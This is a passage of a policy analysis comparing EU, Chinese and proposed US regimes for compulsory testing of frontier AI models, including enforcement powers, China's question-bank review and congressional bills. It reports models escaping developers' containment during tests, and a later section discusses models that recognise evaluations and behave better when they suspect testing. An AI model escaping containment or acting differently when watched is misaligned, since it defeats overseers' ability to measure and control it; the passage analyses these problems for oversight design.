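A provider that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the market.

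Article 92 therefore lets officials demand particular models for stated reasons, and they have to choose which ones. They could hardly test them all, since the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is more than twice the estimated staff of NIST's encryption programme, where compulsory review led to waits of many months, but frontier models are much harder to test than encryption modules.

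The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act from July 2026, did not change Article 91 or Article 92, according to the Commission's consolidated text. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, explains that the Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The postponed rules include one of the Act's few requirements for an outside assessment before sale, which applies to some biometric systems, including face recognition, when the provider hasn't fully followed official European standards.

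### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and general. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out in detail how a developer can comply. Developers who decline to sign the code must still comply with the law.

The Code's safety chapter singles out four kinds of risk, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk it identifies, a signatory describes how the harm could occur, then tests the model and gathers other evidence.

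Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

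Both exceptions are sensible, since repeating a long evaluation for a trivial update would be wasteful, and few people are qualified to test for bioweapons risks. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, and its claim that a new model is as safe as an old one may itself need testing by an outsider.

The evaluators don't have to be public officials, and the developer usually chooses them. The AI Office is working on a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Good evaluators should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence", though a firm paid by the developer probably can't be wholly free of its financial influence.

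The AI Office is also planning a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company for a long period with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what these evaluators should be allowed to publish and when a company could delay or censor a report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies under the present Code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where needed to reduce risks, and a sufficiently safe model is exempt.

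### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported in August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still listed all seven in September 2026, along with Anthropic, though the total had fallen to 21. Many of the other signatories are small firms with no frontier model, so the safety chapter doesn't apply to them.

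Meta refused to sign, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, as TechInformed noted, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the later list.

The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that does not sign must prove compliance by other means, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

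The Code is voluntary, but refusing to sign it makes a demand under Article 92 more likely. This is a sensible design because it directs testers towards the companies they know least about. It also means that readers can infer little about a company's models from its refusal to sign. Meta objected to the whole Code but still has the same legal duties. xAI accepted the chapter on dangerous models and rejected the ones on copyright and transparency, but one would expect a company trying to hide a bad test result to do the opposite.

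### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name the companies, but said some had received no request because they were already in close contact with officials.

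Later requests concerned the models that had broken out of their developers' tests over the summer, including the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. The scientific panel also added questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials asked both companies about every containment breach, whether the EU was affected, and what had changed since.

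The legal duty mattered here because the companies' first, voluntary answers had not satisfied the officials. But a written answer is still the developer's account of its own model. By late November the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including evaluations and, if necessary, fines after the requests for information. They complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

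Three months is too short a time to conclude that the power is going unused. Article 92 makes insufficient information one of the grounds for testing, so sending questions first is natural. But this order slows the process, because a developer that answers each request only partially can delay a test for months and may release a successor model in the meantime.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that had already been downloaded.

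### Can the EU test a model before release?

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the law is less clear. Article 92 doesn't mention timing, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers say this exemption puts the companies' testing out of reach, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same doubt. The question became pressing in September, when Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

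The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use, which would be odd if everything before the sale were exempt. The Commission's guidance for companies outside the Code also mentions access requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes evaluation in the same terms, but neither document can extend the law.

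The Commission's case looks strong when a developer already sells the model in Europe, because how the developer contained the model during testing is relevant to how well the developer manages risk in general. The case looks much weaker for a model that has never been on the European market, which is the kind pre-deployment testers most want to see. Until a court settles the matter, a developer with a dangerous unreleased model has a credible argument for refusing.

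### China: a review before the public launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies need a security assessment and must file with the authorities if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Officials interpret this phrase broadly, so in practice companies have to file for ordinary public chatbots.

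The Measures call this a filing and not a licence, but it works much like a licence. A typical application goes through these steps:

1. The company assesses its training data, its safeguards and the service's answers, or hires another firm to do so.
2. It sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, an assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials access to the service.
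3. The provincial office checks the documents and puts its own questions to the service. If it finds problems, it sends the application back.
4. The central CAC reviews the application and can test the service again.
5. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number, which the company must display.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can usually register with the provincial office, which takes less work than filing. This relies on the original review still being valid when the model is part of a different product.

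### What the question banks measure

The national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and largely follows a technical document from 2024. It is formally only recommended, but regulators use it to judge applications, so companies have little choice but to follow it. It lists 31 risks in five categories. The first covers violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion and separatism to promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

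The company has to write three banks of questions and test the service on random samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

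The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The questions in that bank cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so the service has to discuss sensitive matters in an acceptable way.

Under the 90% rule, a service could fail half the sampled questions on the first category of risks and still pass if all its other answers were acceptable. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks in that category, or 400 out of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. Failing 100 would still leave a score of 90%. The refusal test would catch many such failures, but only on the questions that call for a refusal.

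A service can also pass by chance. One that answers 89% of all questions acceptably has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on a sample of 1,000. A company that drew five samples and reported only the best would pass about 60% of the time, and the same kind of selective reporting worked on Chatbot Arena. The company also writes the questions and judges the answers. The officials' own tests are the more important check because the company can't choose the questions.

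The standard calls for companies to keep their question banks up to date and to repeat the assessment after a major update to the model. In principle this addresses version drift, but the company again decides which updates are major and carries out the new assessment itself.

### Delays, refusals and the public list

Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. Baidu may have spent some of that time improving the product. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were testing models with many questions about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the paper that the company's model had failed at first for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months.

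The market has grown despite the review. More than 700 services had completed a filing by the end of 2025, up from 302 a year earlier. The CAC lists their names, locations and filing dates, but it doesn't publish scores or rejected applications. If a service isn't listed, outsiders can't tell whether it failed, is still waiting, or never applied.

In 2024, local officials in Chongqing ordered a company to shut down an AI service that it was running without an assessment or filing. In 2025, Chinese authorities acted against more than 3,500 products in the first phase of a national campaign against misuse of AI, though many of these had other faults as well.

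The Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can run a model for its own staff without filing, and a developer can sell one abroad without filing. The rule is less clear for publishing a model's weights, because the Measures regulate services and a downloadable file is not obviously a service. Anyone who uses those weights to build a public chatbot in China has to go through the review.

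### Forbidden answers and dangerous abilities

China's review and the EU's rules both use the language of safety, but they deal with different dangers.

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests first | The developer, normally with outside evaluators if it signed the Code | The developer or a firm it hires |
| What the tests look for | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Forbidden political and social content, discrimination, violations of rights |
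| When officials test | If they have grounds to demand access; none announced by late November 2026 | Before a public launch |
| Approval before release | Not needed | Needed for most public services |
| What the public sees | The Code's signatories and some summaries | Names of approved services, without scores |
| Main gaps | Models below the threshold and, arguably, unreleased ones | Research, internal business use, services abroad and probably open weights |

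A content test checks what a service says to an ordinary user, while a capability test checks what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it. The two overlap a little, because a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb would fail both. But a model could decline every forbidden question and still be excellent at breaking into computer networks. DeepSeek's chatbot has a filing in China, yet the company's models did badly in CAISI's jailbreak tests. CAISI tested downloaded copies, which the Chinese review does not cover.

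The 2024 document behind China's national standard told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it included no tests for these abilities. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that include testing by teams that try to make a model misbehave. China's public regime for dangerous capabilities is therefore closer to the voluntary American pledges of 2023 than to China's mandatory rules on content.

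The EU's rules target the right dangers for a frontier model, but the EU has yet to show that it has tested one. Chinese officials who put a few hundred questions to every chatbot learn something about each one, even if the questions are narrow.

### Which models come out, and where

Compulsory evaluation would do Europeans serious harm if it kept good models from them, and would benefit them if it kept out dangerous ones. So far there is little sign of either. Since 2024 Meta has withheld some of its image-handling models from users in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. But Meta decided this before the Act's testing duties applied, and the dispute was mainly about the use of personal data for training. Outsiders also have no simple way to check which models are missing. When journalists asked in September which versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined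 to say, according to Cornelißen.

Developers of closed models have an incentive to delay a European release, because they can launch elsewhere first and learn from early users before taking on the Act's duties. Delay achieves much less for open-weight models, because people in Europe can download them from wherever the developer published them.

China's rules more clearly affect which products companies offer in which markets. A developer can release its weights worldwide immediately and adapt a separate service to the domestic review. The review is one reason foreign companies are largely absent from the Chinese public market, but OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to offer their services in mainland China. Apple chose to partner with Alibaba, a Chinese company. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC was holding up their application because of the trade dispute with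 the United States. If so, the delay, like AISI's loss of access to American models in September 2026, had little to do with model quality.

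## American bills for compulsory testing, and the arguments over them

Several bills in the US Congress would give officials the right to examine frontier models before release, whether or not the developer agrees. None had become law by early December 2026. The bills differ on who should do the testing, how early it should start and whether a bad result should stop a launch.

### What the bills would require

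Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would cover anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply any materials it needed on request, including the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

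Releasing a system without complying would be illegal and carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer would comply by taking part in the programme, whatever the test found. The bill sets no pass mark and no deadline for submitting a model, so a company that had joined but received no request could apparently release an untested model. The department would send its report to the developer and its recommendations to Congress, but the bill does not require it to publish scores.

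Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has written two bills. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from July, would give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to provide access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could not block a release based on its findings, and developers would not have to follow its security advice. NIST would also keep a registry of frontier models, where developers attest that they submitted their models. If NIST published the registry, outsiders could see which models had not been submitted.

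Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that developers would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

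The third proposal is a draft that Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune have been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such proof need not involve submitting a model. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing, but the negotiators had not decided who would run the tests.

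| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Warner, July | Warner, September | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Providers of models with dangerous abilities | Frontier developers | Developers of the most advanced models, if the draft requires submission |
| To whom | Department of Energy | NSA | AI Safety Board | Undecided |
| Time before release | None fixed | 21 days | 45 days | Not reported |
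| Power to block after a bad result | None | None | Not reported | Yes, subject to the courts |
| Minimum penalty | $1 million a day | $100,000 a day | Not reported | Not reported |

Over a year, the minimum fine comes to $365 million under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and $36.5 million under Warner's July bill. A company with $10 billion in revenue might accept the smaller fine to launch on time, though a court could impose a larger one.

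### Where the bills stand

On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that a federal law should also deal with the patchwork of state rules.

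Cruz's own talks had stalled by then. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Two weeks earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal had asked for a vote on their bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Their bill and Warner's July bill both remain in committee.

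All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) predicts more activity once Democrats take control of both chambers. Cruz would then lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, but most bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could veto them. In mid-September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. Two weeks later, he signed a joint statement with technology executives saying it might eventually "make sense to codify" their safety commitments.

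A rival House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have the Commerce Department license private organisations to assess the largest developers. The department could revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The risk of losing a licence gives assessors more reason to be strict than TRUSTe had when it sold privacy seals. But developers would submit to a private firm, and the assessment would cover a developer's whole system for managing risk, of which model tests are only one part.

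### California, New York and Illinois

State legislation has advanced further than the federal bills, but it mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

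Neither law requires a developer to submit a model to a public tester, and the Illinois law doesn't appear to either. A California developer decides what goes in its framework but then has to follow it, so it can't simply stop testing to have nothing to report.

Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three legislators behind these laws called on AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models, with independent verification. The laws gave the legislators no way to order such a slowdown.

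The Senate draft would override state AI laws. A House draft from June would have suspended state laws on model development for three years while requiring audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Giving up state laws for a federal requirement is risky for supporters of testing, since a later administration could neglect to enforce that requirement, much as the FDA neglected to enforce the law on reporting drug trials.

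### What compulsion would add

A compulsory testing law would cover developers without a CAISI agreement, such as Meta, and any models that the signatories would rather not submit. One counterargument is that most of the leading American developers already take part, so the law would add fewer companies than its supporters imply. It would also have little effect on Chinese developers, who can publish a model's weights from China and ignore an American fine. The law would probably achieve more by covering every model from the companies that have already signed.

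Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's September bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share price. A developer that waits 45 days for testers is at a disadvantage if its rival releases a model immediately, and a rule that applies to both removes that disadvantage.

The same 45 days are harder, however, on a start-up that may be running out of money than on a large company that can live on its existing products. Large companies may even welcome rules that they can afford and helped to write. Newsweek reports that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, complained along these lines when Anthropic's chief executive promised to take part in the coming debate over legislation.

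Britain's loss of access in September shows the weakness of relying on goodwill. An American right of access would be easier to enforce than a British one, since the companies and their computers are mostly within reach of American courts. But testers also need the company's engineers to explain odd results and supply a version of the model without safeguards, and a company that resents the testing may do only the minimum the law requires.

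Mandatory testing should also make results easier to compare, if every model takes the same test under the same conditions. But NIST has produced comparable face recognition scores for years without requiring developers to participate. The "standardized and classified" tests in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials compare developers, but customers would learn nothing new.

### Delay, leaks and too few testers

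Opponents of compulsory testing worry most about delay, often with China in mind. AISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at cyber tasks. A 45-day wait would use up between a fifth and a little over a third of that lead if the developer would otherwise have launched at the start of it. The delay would often be shorter, because government testers can work during the last weeks before a launch, while companies run their own tests and give selected customers previews.

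Warner's July bill would also prevent a testing backlog from delaying a release, as it can in NIST's encryption programme, where a product must wait for its certificate however long the queue. Under the bill, a developer that gave the NSA access to a model 21 days before launch could release it on schedule even if the agency had not begun testing it. The public may then get a model that has met the legal requirement without any testing.

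Staffing decides how often that would happen. CAISI has completed about two evaluations a month. If each took the full 45 days, it would have about three under way at any time:

24 models a year × 45 days ÷ 365 days ≈ 3

If Congress also required testing of substantial updates, and this brought in 100 models a year, the number would rise to about 12. People with the necessary skills are scarce, and AI companies pay them well. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up its programme and authorises no money for it. Supporters can fairly answer that a legal duty gives Congress a reason to pay for testers, and that officials can start with the most capable models.

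Submitting a model also means trusting the tester to keep it secure. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. The July Warner bill would require developers to send their weights to the NSA, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could require training data as well. NetChoice, a technology industry group, similarly warned that the audits and data-sharing rules in the June House draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the news syndicator ArcaMax. The best way to address these concerns is to give testers only the access a test needs. Testers can run many tests over a connection to the developer's computers, provided the developer turns the safeguards off. If testers need the weights, they could examine them on the developer's premises.

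### Small developers, open models and foreign launches

Few small companies could afford to train a system above 10^26 operations, so the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold excludes most of them. The bill may still cover some people who never trained such a system. A university laboratory that substantially modified a very large open-weight model would count as its developer and be subject to the same minimum fine as a company worth a trillion dollars. Warner's July bill has no size threshold and covers any model that shows dangerous abilities or "could be modified" to show them.

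Open-weight developers also object that waiting for tests before each release would slow their work, because they often publish early versions and improve them in public. But they cannot recall a model once they have released its weights, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. A reasonable compromise would exempt small modifications unless they add a dangerous ability or remove safeguards.

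An American company probably could not avoid testing by launching abroad first. Both the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Warner's July bill apply to "interstate or foreign commerce", so a launch in Singapore would count. The bills might not reach a foreign company that sells nothing in the United States, and strict rules might in time persuade some developers to set up elsewhere. A mass departure is unlikely, because the American market is large and frontier laboratories are difficult to move.

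A duty that begins 21 or 45 days before launch could come too late for a model that breaks out during its developer's own tests, as could the 30-day review under Order 14409. The Hawley–Blumenthal duty starts when a developer takes steps to begin training, so officials could ask questions much earlier.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous

A government that can block a model may be tempted to use the power against answers it dislikes. In China, that is the stated purpose of the review. In the United States, it would more likely happen informally, with a company softening its chatbot's answers about the president while it waited for approval. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves some room for this, because the incidents it tells officials to assess include a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Officials from different parties would test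 for very different things under that wording.

Yet the voluntary system has not kept politics out. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market without a testing law. In August Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Sen. Warner's office. A statute could improve on this by limiting tests to named dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, requiring written reasons for blocking a model, and giving the company a quick hearing in court. The Senate draft allows a court challenge. Without the other two limits, a judge would have little basis for reviewing the decision.

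### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-run compulsory test can make people overconfident, because they tend to treat a pass as proof of safety. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because they had software that detected the tests and cut emissions while they ran. An AI model may detect a test and behave differently without any software written for that purpose.

In 2025, several developers and outside research groups reported that leading models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Some behaved better when they wrote this. By 2026, this was a standard caution in safety reports, and newer models were generally better at telling tests from real use. AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 showed that suspecting a test doesn't always improve behaviour.

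Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would record misbehaviour in 1% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate of 5%.

This weakens the case for relying on a test before launch, whether voluntary or compulsory, though it affects some tests more than others. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the testers know that it can, whatever it believed about the exercise. A good result on honesty or restraint is much weaker evidence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill directs officials to look for systems that hide their abilities and calls for "blind model evaluations" without defining them.

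Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and the nearest equivalent for AI is evidence from ordinary use. The incident reports in Warner's September bill would supply some of this evidence, but only about failures that a developer notices and admits. Testers could also compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its use by real users, if the law protected those users' privacy. A voluntary agreement could provide the same records, but companies have less reason to volunteer evidence of their failures than to give testers access to a model for a few weeks.

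### Narrower duties

Congress could limit compulsory testing to models above a threshold. A computing threshold has the same weakness as in the EU, and the higher American figure makes it worse. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only about a thirtieth of the computing in the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. The threshold needs to fall as training becomes more efficient, but under that bill a new definition would need the approval of Congress. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold by regulation, but not lower it.

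A threshold based on ability, as in Warner's July bill, measures the right thing, but someone, usually the developer, must first test the model to find out whether the testing duty applies. The FRONTIER Act adds a third measure, the size of the company. It requires outside assessments only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Those figures are simple to audit and spare small firms, but a well-funded newcomer with a dangerous model and few customers would be exempt.

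Another design would require access only on demand, as the EU's rules do. Officials could then focus on the models that worry them most and add some at random to keep all developers prepared. If they randomly picked one release in four, a company that released ten models would have a 94% chance of having at least one tested. Officials would need far fewer testers than if they examined every model. They could test models before release only if developers had to announce launches in advance, and the first months of the EU's rules suggest that officials with a choice will start by sending developers questions.

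Governments can also make testing a condition of public purchasing, as they have for encryption modules. In May, the administration was considering something similar, with the Pentagon doing the testing. A government needs no general power over private companies to set a purchasing rule, and it can insist on testing the exact version it will use. Companies that earn their money from consumers and publishers of free models could still decline. The federal government is a far larger customer than Virginia's police, but if it tested only the models it bought, it could miss one that someone else uses to attack it.
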